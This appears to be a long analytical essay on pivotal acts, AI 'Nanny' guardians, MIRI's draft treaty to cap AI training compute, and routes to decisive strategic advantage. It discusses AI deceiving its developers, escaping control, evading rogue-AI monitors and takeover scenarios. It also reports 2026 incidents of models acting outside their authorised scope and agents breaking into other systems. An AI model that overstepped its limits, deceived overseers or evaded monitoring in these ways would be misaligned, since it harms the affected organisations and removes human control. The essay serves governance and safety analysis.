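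P rises as rivals catch up, because the guardian has more projects to stop and each is harder to stop. It also rises as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, because millions of home computers are much harder to find than a few giant computing centres. Rivals can also lower D, since a project that fears losing its lead has less time to train and test its system.

P would be lower if the guardian didn't need to shut down its rivals. Another commenter on Critch's essay asked why a safe AI couldn't protect people while other projects continued, for instance by deploying vaccines against new viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and helping the parties reach agreements. This would take less force than closing every laboratory. But the same commenter thought the idea had a serious weakness, because safety takes time and money and less cautious projects might therefore overtake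 the safe one.

D depends mostly on how reliably training works. An unaligned AI becomes dangerous as soon as it can do irreparable harm, and good training could raise D above that level. *AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Developers can't use trial and error on a system whose failure would kill them, so they have to train weaker versions and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Some problems may not appear in those versions. For example, an AI might become able to deceive its programmers about its aims only at a higher level of capability. The AI also can't practise the pivotal act itself, such as burning all the GPUs, because people would notice repeated failed attempts. Both its ability and its good behaviour would therefore have to carry over to a task far outside its training.

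This argument is strong for acts without precedent but weaker for tasks that developers can rehearse. They could test a system on any number of harmless examples before using it to look for unlicensed computing centres in satellite images, and a mistake would matter little if people checked its findings.

The two thresholds also measure capability as a single number, but a system can be strong at one thing and hopeless at another. Perhaps a guardian could have every ability that P requires and lack the ones that would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because any method of driving red cars also works on blue ones. He is right about closely related skills, but AlphaFold 2, an AI he mentions for its success in predicting the shapes of proteins, can't plan a military campaign. Whether a guardian could be both strong enough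 and safe enough therefore depends on which abilities it needs. Breaking into rivals' computers takes nearly the same skills as escaping control, while recognising things in pictures takes skills that have little in common with those.

### The evidence of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models, broad systems short of AGI, had acted outside their authorised scope during tests and intruded on other organisations' real computer systems.

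These incidents don't establish where D lies, because D is about harm that people can't stop or repair, and in these cases the developers survived to investigate and publish what had happened. The incidents would put D at or below the level of today's systems if "dangerous" meant only "able to do real harm against its makers' wishes". They are better evidence about training, because they show that current methods don't reliably keep capable systems within their instructions. That makes it harder to believe that training has raised D much above the level at which an unaligned system would be dangerous.

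These incidents don't show how often such behaviour would occur in a system with a different job, or whether developers can train it away. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from failures in systems too weak to kill them, but he doubts that the lessons will hold for stronger systems. Incidents in weaker systems can't show whether they will.

### Would a Nanny be easier to make safe?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then colleagues of Yudkowsky, argued in 2012 that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. If they are right, settling for the weaker machine gains little, because it too is above D.

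The argument is persuasive for the machine Goertzel describes, which has "mildly superhuman intelligence" and watches the whole world. Its makers would have to give it the goals they intended and make sure it kept them. It would have to accept correction and distinguish dangerous research from harmless research that looks similar. A safe superintelligence would need all of this too. The main additional thing it would need is a way to preserve its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself.

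Goertzel's 2011 replies to his critics came before Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection but cover much of the same ground. One critic asked why the Nanny wouldn't drop its original goals and become a dictator. Goertzel answers that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems. He sees no reason why an AI whose design inclines it to pursue certain goals would change them.

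That reasonably answers the fear that the machine will turn greedy, but it doesn't help if the makers specified the goals badly. Stability then makes matters worse, because the machine will keep pursuing the wrong goals and prevent anyone from building the technology to overrule it.

To guard against the Nanny misreading its goals, Goertzel relies mainly on requiring it to keep an open mind about its instructions. He adds that people should get a feel for how it works in practice before giving it too much power. This is sensible, but it runs into the problem of the first critical try. A Nanny with little power can't seize the world's robot factories, so its good behaviour during the trial is limited evidence of how it will behave once it controls them.

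Someone also suggested to Goertzel that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AGI that kept its friendly goals. He finds this "wholly implausible", because a Nanny never has to keep its goals while radically improving itself.

He is probably right that a Nanny would be easier to make safe than a superintelligence, but Muehlhauser and Salamon can accept this, because making a Nanny safe may still be too hard. That depends on how much of the difficulty comes from self-improvement and how much from giving an AI the right goals at all. Developers in 2026 can't write goals directly into their strongest systems, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from giving an AI the right goals, and a Nanny doesn't avoid that problem.

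In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin looks for the simplest and safest AI that could do the Nanny's job, and suggests an upload, a human mind copied into a computer. He expects an upload to be less risky because it would be more like a person. It would have values that we understand, and nobody would need to write them down as a list of goals. But it would lose the advantage that Goertzel claims for a machine, because if power corrupts people because of their psychology, it could also corrupt a copy of a person.

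### A narrow system run by people

Yudkowsky's argument is about AGI, and it doesn't obviously apply to Turchin's other plan, in which a state's secret service takes control with the help of narrow AI. A system that only recognises faces or predicts troop movements has no plans of its own to turn against its operators, and it may never come close to D.

The danger then comes mostly from the people using the system. They could start a world war by overestimating their lead, or win and rule badly. The builders in Goertzel's plan might also secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replies that they would have good reasons not to, since anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor safeguard, because people who controlled the world's most powerful machine would be very hard to capture. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project,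 which would reduce the risk more.

A narrow system run by people could still do better by Yudkowsky's own standard, which requires only a significant chance that anyone survives. Even a corrupt world government would probably want living subjects. But that standard is so low that a nuclear war over the attempt to set up such a government could meet it while killing billions.

His argument does apply to this plan on P. People would have to do most of the strategic thinking themselves, against opponents who are about as clever and may have similar tools. If narrow AI leaves them roughly level with their rivals, it won't make them any more able to impose their will. So the plan needs either a large lead in some decisive narrow ability or a lot of power from other sources.

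The work of policing AI also puts pressure on operators to use broader systems. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch's sequel to his first essay, readers discussed a network of computers that would watch for rogue AI. One of them argued that every version has a problem:

- If the detector is imprecise and reacts quickly, it shuts down everybody's computers.
- If it is imprecise and reacts reluctantly, a rogue AI can probably escape notice.
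- If it is precise but never updated, its designers must have got a very hard task right once and for all, without testing it on newer AI.
- If its designers keep it precise with constant updates, each update gives an attacker another way in.

A commenter with a career in hardware and software thought that good engineering could limit the last problem. The monitoring computers could send only alerts in a fixed format to a central machine cut off from the wider internet, and people could review each alert before anyone acted on it. But the commenter pointed out that the detector could fail without being hacked if it missed a rogue AI. To keep up with new kinds of AI, the detector would probably need to become more capable. The operators might start with a narrow system well below D and find after a few years that they depended on a much broader one.

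### What the plan does to everyone else

Critch's own objection would apply even if P were below D. He thinks that intending a pivotal act does harm even before anyone carries it out. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* is about plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which for Critch includes hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and threatening to do such things.

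A project with this aim has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that other institutions won't want to work with them, and that as the team grows its members will start to distrust each other. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may do something rash. Rivals who learn of the plan, perhaps from former staff, will fear for their property and physical safety, and will take more risks to build a powerful system first. If he is right, the plan makes its own success less likely, because frightened rivals are harder to stop, which raises P, and everyone rushes training more, which lowers D.

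*Claim*, an EA Forum post on whether credible plans for a pivotal act could drive a race, models the situation as a game between two developers. An existential catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer and the status quo is worth 0. A developer gets u₁ if it builds the first friendly AI and a smaller amount, u₂, if the other does. In the simplest version, whoever builds it gains immediate control of all other AI development.

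Suppose the attempt has a chance q of ending in catastrophe, and that if both developers race, each is equally likely to finish first. A developer that stays out while the other builds can expect (1 − q)u₂ − q. If it races, it can expect (1 − q)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − q, which is higher by (1 − q)(u₁ − u₂)/2.

For example, let q be 0.5, u₁ be 0.8 and u₂ be −0.2. Building alone is worth −0.1, so both developers would rather that nobody built anything. But a developer that expects the other to build gets −0.6 by staying out and −0.35 by racing, so suspicion alone is enough to start a race. If the winner didn't dominate the loser, u₂ might be 0.7, and racing would then gain a developer only 0.025 instead of 0.25. A small drawback to racing would then deter it. The numbers are invented, but they show why a credible plan to control everyone else could make a race more likely.

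Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first group with a safe AGI must therefore shut down the others itself. Before it gets that far, it will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and the outsiders can then help regulate AI. He also wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he thinks companies developing AGI shouldn't be the ones planning to do it.

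One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts have considered this option but are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make it care. Another suspected that most supporters would admit that a pivotal act will probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work. The commenter who described the trade-off between technical and political ability was a little more hopeful, saying that a shock such as COVID-19 can change governments' priorities, even if it doesn't make them smarter, and that people who have prepared can make use of that.

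In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, but concludes that because any pivotal act is dangerous, no single institution or AI should attempt one. Many states and companies could instead make the change in pieces. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with devices around the world that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

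Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how scary such things are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less scary. The criticism is fair, and Critch himself says his example needs many more details. Even so, if many states shared the work, none of them would have to conquer the rest. But they would still have to coerce any country that stayed out and had the means to build a dangerous AI.

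Another commenter argued that Critch conflates two meanings of "safer". When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious project that refuses to act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself without making a disaster any less likely overall. The commenter expects some AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, and expects cautious projects to be slower than reckless ones, so to them any unnecessary delay to the cautious projects looks suicidal. They also want people to discuss pivotal acts openly now, because a group that improvises one at the last minute is more likely to cause a catastrophe. But open discussion could also alarm rivals, as Critch's point about fear suggests.

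Much of the disagreement depends on when governments would act. If demonstrations with weaker systems persuade them early, they can supply most of the force themselves, and the AI they need may be weak enough to be safe. If they wait until several projects can destroy the world, the AI will have to supply nearly all the force, and Yudkowsky's dilemma is at its strongest.

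## The case for buying time by agreement between states

If enough governments agreed to stop the development of dangerous AI, nobody would have to conquer the world to gain time to deliberate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium of this kind, based partly on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a later, detailed draft of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues add that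 even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

They think the halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. People could keep using existing systems. If states adopted the agreement in time, the world's strongest AI would remain a broad system short of AGI while the agreement lasted.

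### What the draft would ban

AI improves because developers use more computation in training and find better algorithms. The draft restricts both. It measures training computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs).

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an official list |
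| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Developers had released many of these openly, so governments could not recall them but could try to stop people from training them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

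The research ban exists because better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computation. It covers more efficient training methods, ways of spreading training across small scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organisations.

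Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Watching these researchers would be far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon, which monitors everybody. But Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI, which would be much harder to detect than a large training run.

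### Finding and watching the chips

States can check the limits on training because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

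Scher and colleagues would have states register the largest clusters first. States would register clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. The rest could take two years. This timetable conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives states 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s.

The longer estimate is more believable, because small clusters are much harder to find. Satellite images can show a huge data centre and its power lines, but investigators would need sales records, interviews and informers to find a hundred chips. Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

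The delay matters because, by their figures, 100 H100s could complete a banned training run in about four months. One such run wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since many existing models exceed the limit. It would be more dangerous if someone combined several hidden clusters or found a much better algorithm.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Taiwan's political status complicates the agreement, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

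Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let people run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. If they still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owners would have to switch the chips off.

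This part of the plan may be out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That is harder to assume about the much stronger models of late 2026. If the permitted models can do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which would be more intrusive and less reliable. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still claimed that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" and warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

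### Breaches, withdrawal and the end of the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections.

If a state or company broke the rules, members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any member could act on credible evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. In effect, the treaty would authorise deterrence by sabotage. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian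 nuclear sites in June 2025.

Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could attack the project.

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest states might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. A cautious project under global monitoring could then proceed. They expect this might take decades.

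Members would hold a review conference every three years, but any amendment would need the Council's consensus. So either the United States or China could block a legal end to the restrictions after the other had decided it was safe to lift them. The veto prevents a hasty end to the pause, but a government that benefited from the pause could also use the veto to prolong it.

### Would the coalition be a singleton?

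Bostrom argues that a group that gets a decisive lead and then forms a singleton may keep most of the benefits. A singleton set up by agreement before anyone has that lead could share the benefits more fairly, and it would avoid the risks of imposing one by force on states that can fight back.

On a strict reading of his definition, MIRI's coalition probably wouldn't be a singleton, even if its ban worked perfectly. The coalition would control only AI chips and some kinds of research, not taxation or territory, and the draft forbids members to use Protective Actions for annexation or regime change.

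The case for calling the coalition a singleton is stronger if one authority only has to be able to enforce its ban against every state. Bostrom says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and the race to superintelligence is such a problem. The coalition could also grow much like his self-enforcing moral code. Only members could buy and operate large numbers of AI chips, so states outside would have a reason to join, and members would watch each other for cheating. If every state accepted an authority that could hold them all to the ban, that authority would be a singleton by consent in this looser sense.

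Whether it had that power would depend on its two strongest members. Together, the United States and China could probably impose the ban on almost anyone else, but neither could safely impose it on the other. A great power that left is supposed to lose its chips and risk attack, but an air strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. If either country can leave whenever it likes, the world still has at least two independent powers at the top, cooperating only for now. David Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, and that description fits better than "world government".

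Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make leaving the coalition harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either would bring the coalition closer to a singleton, because members could disable a departing power's AI without bombing it. But a country with its own chip factories could eventually build replacements. And if the coalition became oppressive, the same controls would make it harder to escape.

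### Secret projects and defection

A secret government project is the hardest case for the inspectors. States that suspect cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of the site, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so under the current draft either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. These two countries are the most able to run a secret project, and each most wants to inspect the other.

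Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would each keep their own intelligence operations against the other as well as relying on the Council, and the technical body would have to give both countries all its information. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large secret project would need researchers, engineers and suppliers, some of whom might be afraid of what they were building. The offer would help expose a project with thousands of chips, but would be much less useful against a few researchers looking for a better algorithm. An unexplained refusal to allow an inspection would also be evidence of a violation, though the other country would still have to decide what to do about it.

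Open defection is a different problem, because detecting it doesn't stop it. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that abandoned the agreement might build a superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they expect good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the ban to be enough. Their argument is more convincing for small states than for nuclear powers. They acknowledge that sanctions have failed against a determined state, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons.

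Still, a country that cheated on this agreement and built an uncontrollable superintelligence would destroy itself along with its rivals, whereas cheating on most arms treaties, for example by secretly building extra missiles, gives a country an advantage. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat. But a leader who thinks his own scientists have solved alignment will see a huge advantage in being first, and secrecy would keep outsiders from checking whether they had.

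Another objection is that governments could use the monitoring of chips and researchers for repression. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is far off, states would be creating new surveillance powers now to prevent a distant concentration of power.

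### The Baruch Plan and the fear of freezing a lead

The best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that this followed the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an official American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under the plan, nations would hand the technology over to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

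The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent, and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

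Baruch's organisation would have been closer to a singleton than MIRI's coalition, because no great power could have vetoed its punishments. That also gave great powers a reason to refuse to join. Scher and colleagues instead give China the same vetoes as the United States, which makes the agreement easier for China to accept but leaves the coalition with less power over both countries.

Even with equal votes, a pause could freeze one country's lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan, but the plan would preserve that lead in one respect. Companies could keep using models trained before the agreement, however much computation the training took, while nobody could train new ones on that scale. If American models were better when the pause began, China could be stuck with inferior ones for decades. Shared access to the best existing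 models would help, and an early stage of MIRI's plan includes pooled resources for countries without full AI programmes.

The follower might still do better by accepting a pause, but only if it expects to lose the race. In that case, a pause protects it from a rival with a decisive advantage, which matters more than having some inferior models. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, doubts that China expects to lose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If each side thinks it can win, and neither thinks that winning would be fatal, both will prefer to continue.

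In one way, AI should be easier to control than the atomic bomb was in 1946. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give up a weapon it already holds while trusting others not to build one. The disadvantage is that nobody has seen what a superintelligence can do, whereas Hiroshima had already convinced governments that atomic bombs were dangerous.

### How far governments and companies have gone

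Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't yet willing to adopt their agreement, so they describe a possible route in six stages. States would begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information, then set up secure communication channels and give notice of major training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third stage, and the full agreement in the fourth. The last two stages would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

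In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slowdown in July 2026, as did "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. AI companies also signed an accord at the White House, but it is voluntary, so it gives a company little protection against a competitor that decides to go faster.

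The main step between governments came in late September, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The name suggests more than the two countries agreed, since Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and the Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither statement mentions a limit on training, chips or research.

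Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were due to advance the dialogue at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

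The channel may also be hard to operate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. But he expects the talks to help both governments understand the risks, which is roughly what the early stages of MIRI's plan are for.

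Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger. The events of 2026 are only a weak test of this, because that year's incidents did limited damage. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. After the first incident, the United States and China agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but the American president still treated a slowdown as a threat to his country's lead. To accept MIRI's agreement, he and Xi would have to believe that winning the race was more dangerous than giving it up.

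## Whether a system short of AGI could win a decisive advantage

Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that an AI could win a decisive strategic advantage without an intelligence explosion if it became good at gaining power before it became good at programming AI. An explosion would begin once an AI was far enough ahead of human researchers at building better AI, and the AI would have a decisive advantage once it was far enough ahead of humanity at getting its way in the world. Which happens first depends on how quickly machines acquire each skill. Relative to how hard people find them, some intellectual tasks are much easier for machines than others, and in 2017 machines couldn't yet program AI well. Mennen allowed that taking over the world might also be especially hard for machines, but he saw no strong reason to think it was harder for them than programming AI.

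Since then, machines have become much better at programming. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes software development as a relatively mature use of AI, while AI's abilities in other kinds of engineering are only starting to develop. AI research involves more than writing code, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But today's broad systems look closer to speeding up AI research than to defeating an army, so Mennen's order of events now seems less likely to come about by itself.

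People could still bring it about on purpose, for instance by building narrow systems for an intelligence service and keeping them away from AI research. Mennen also describes an AI that could build a more capable successor but refrains because it can't make the successor share its preferences. He thinks this is more likely if the AI has no explicit description of its own preferences, which is true of today's neural networks.

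Mennen expects an advantage of this kind to be less decisive. The AI's lead over people would be smaller, so its bid for power would be more likely to fail and attempts to contain it would be more likely to work. The advantage would probably also come more slowly, which would give several AIs time to overtake humanity without overtaking each other. One of his readers expected no singleton in such a world, because companies would sell roughly human-level AIs worldwide for many purposes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guardian, because a lead over unaided people isn't decisive if rival states have similar machines.

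### Doing damage and taking control

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that to win a decisive advantage, an AI must have some offensive capability that exceeds humanity's defences. The AI doesn't have to be far more intelligent than people in general. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might be enough. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that a defender has to succeed every time because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

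That asymmetry helps someone who wants to do damage but hinders someone who wants to take control, because a would-be ruler has to stop everyone else from hitting back. Against a nuclear power, the ruler would have to neutralize every weapon, since the defender could retaliate with only a few. So a small edge in attack is more likely to give an AI a major strategic advantage than a decisive one.

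Sotala mentions two other obstacles to taking control. An AI that destroyed civilisation while it still depended on power stations run by people would destroy itself too, so it needs the ability to rebuild. An AI that cares about the people now alive can't use the most destructive methods, and may need more sophisticated abilities to win without them. The second obstacle is especially serious for a guardian meant to give humanity time to deliberate. Its operators would have to win without wrecking the society that will do the deliberating, which rules out the weapons for which a small advantage is most likely to be enough.

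For similar reasons, Pimpale makes willingness part of the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. He says an actor has a decisive advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development. A weapon that would kill nearly everyone might give this advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it. Bostrom keeps the advantage separate from the willingness to use it. Pimpale's version is more useful here because a plan can't create time to deliberate if its operators would refuse to carry it out.

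### Turchin's routes to power

Turchin's narrow systems would have to meet Sotala's condition without general intelligence. He thinks a real advantage would probably take several such systems together, along with a lot of money, many experts and good coordination. In 2018, he thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination. His routes to such an advantage fall roughly into five groups.

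Intelligence gathering is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage. A state that could learn all its rivals' secrets while protecting its own would know where they were weak. Turchin's example is the machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. But the Allies still needed huge armies and years of fighting to win, because knowing what an enemy will do is useful only to a side with the forces to exploit it.

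Cyber operations could disrupt a rival's communications or infrastructure. This might be very valuable at the start of a war, but the victim would begin repairs at once, and the attacker would need some other kind of force to turn a few days of disruption into lasting control of the country.

Turchin also imagines AI that finds a way to disarm a nuclear rival. He compares geopolitics to Go, a board game that AI already plays far better than people do. In the discussion of Mennen's essay, a reader replied that the real world, unlike Go, has no fixed set of moves. Another pointed out that states probably already use narrow AI to help human planners, so an attacker would have to beat people and machines working together. Turchin concedes that a perfect model of the world is unlikely without AGI.

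Better manufacturing could produce cheaper, deadlier weapons in large numbers. This route is slower than the others, and rivals can see new factories and satellites.

The evidence that political influence could provide a decisive advantage is weak. Turchin cites the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which supposedly helped decide the 2016 American election, and says that in some sense a world takeover using AI has already happened. But one of Mennen's readers quoted a *New York Times* report that in an early test, more than half the Oklahoma voters the firm had identified as Ted Cruz supporters favoured someone else. Even a system that reliably won elections would give its owner control of one government until the next vote, and would be much less useful against a state without free elections.

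Turchin expects any decisive advantage to be temporary, lasting perhaps no more than a year. The holder may not realise it has one, because rivals conceal what they can do. In 1947, for example, the Soviet Union vaguely claimed that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which made it harder for the Americans to judge their lead. Turchin concludes that a group would first need to dominate in intelligence gathering, so that it knew what all its opponents could do. The Allied codebreakers had such knowledge. They could infer that they were ahead, because Germany and its allies would have switched to harder codes if they had built similar machines.

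This is a good reason to begin with intelligence gathering, but that leaves less time for everything else. A group with a year's lead might spend much of the year confirming that it is ahead, and then have to decide quickly whether to start a war.

### Disarming a nuclear power

A state that can still destroy its attacker's cities is very hard to coerce. The hardest part of a takeover is therefore removing a rival's *second strike*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how, during the Cold War, either superpower could expect a second strike to destroy it if it attacked the other.

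An attacker would need to be almost perfectly reliable to disable a whole nuclear arsenal. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average, 3 warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of disabling each warhead.

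Real warheads don't survive independently of one another, because many share a submarine, a base or a communications network. Suppose the warheads come in groups, and the attacker either disables a whole group or misses all of it. The average number of survivors stays the same, but the chance of disabling every warhead rises greatly.

| How the 300 warheads are grouped | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
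|---|---|---|
| 300 separate warheads | 3 | 5% |
| 30 groups of 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 3 groups of 100 | 3 | 97% |
| One group of 300 | 3 | 99% |

A weakness that affects the whole arsenal, such as a flaw in the network that carries launch orders, would therefore help an attacker far more than slightly better aim. But if an attack on that weakness failed, the defender would still have all 300 warheads.

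The attacker's plan can also have a shared weakness. If there is a one-in-ten chance that decoys have fooled the AI that locates the launchers, the plan has at most a 90% chance of complete success, however accurate the missiles are. Defenders can increase the attacker's doubt fairly cheaply.

### How secure are the weapons?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI, unless the advances come very fast. They explained why in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025. In their view, to overcome deterrence an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or build defences good enough to stop any remaining missiles.

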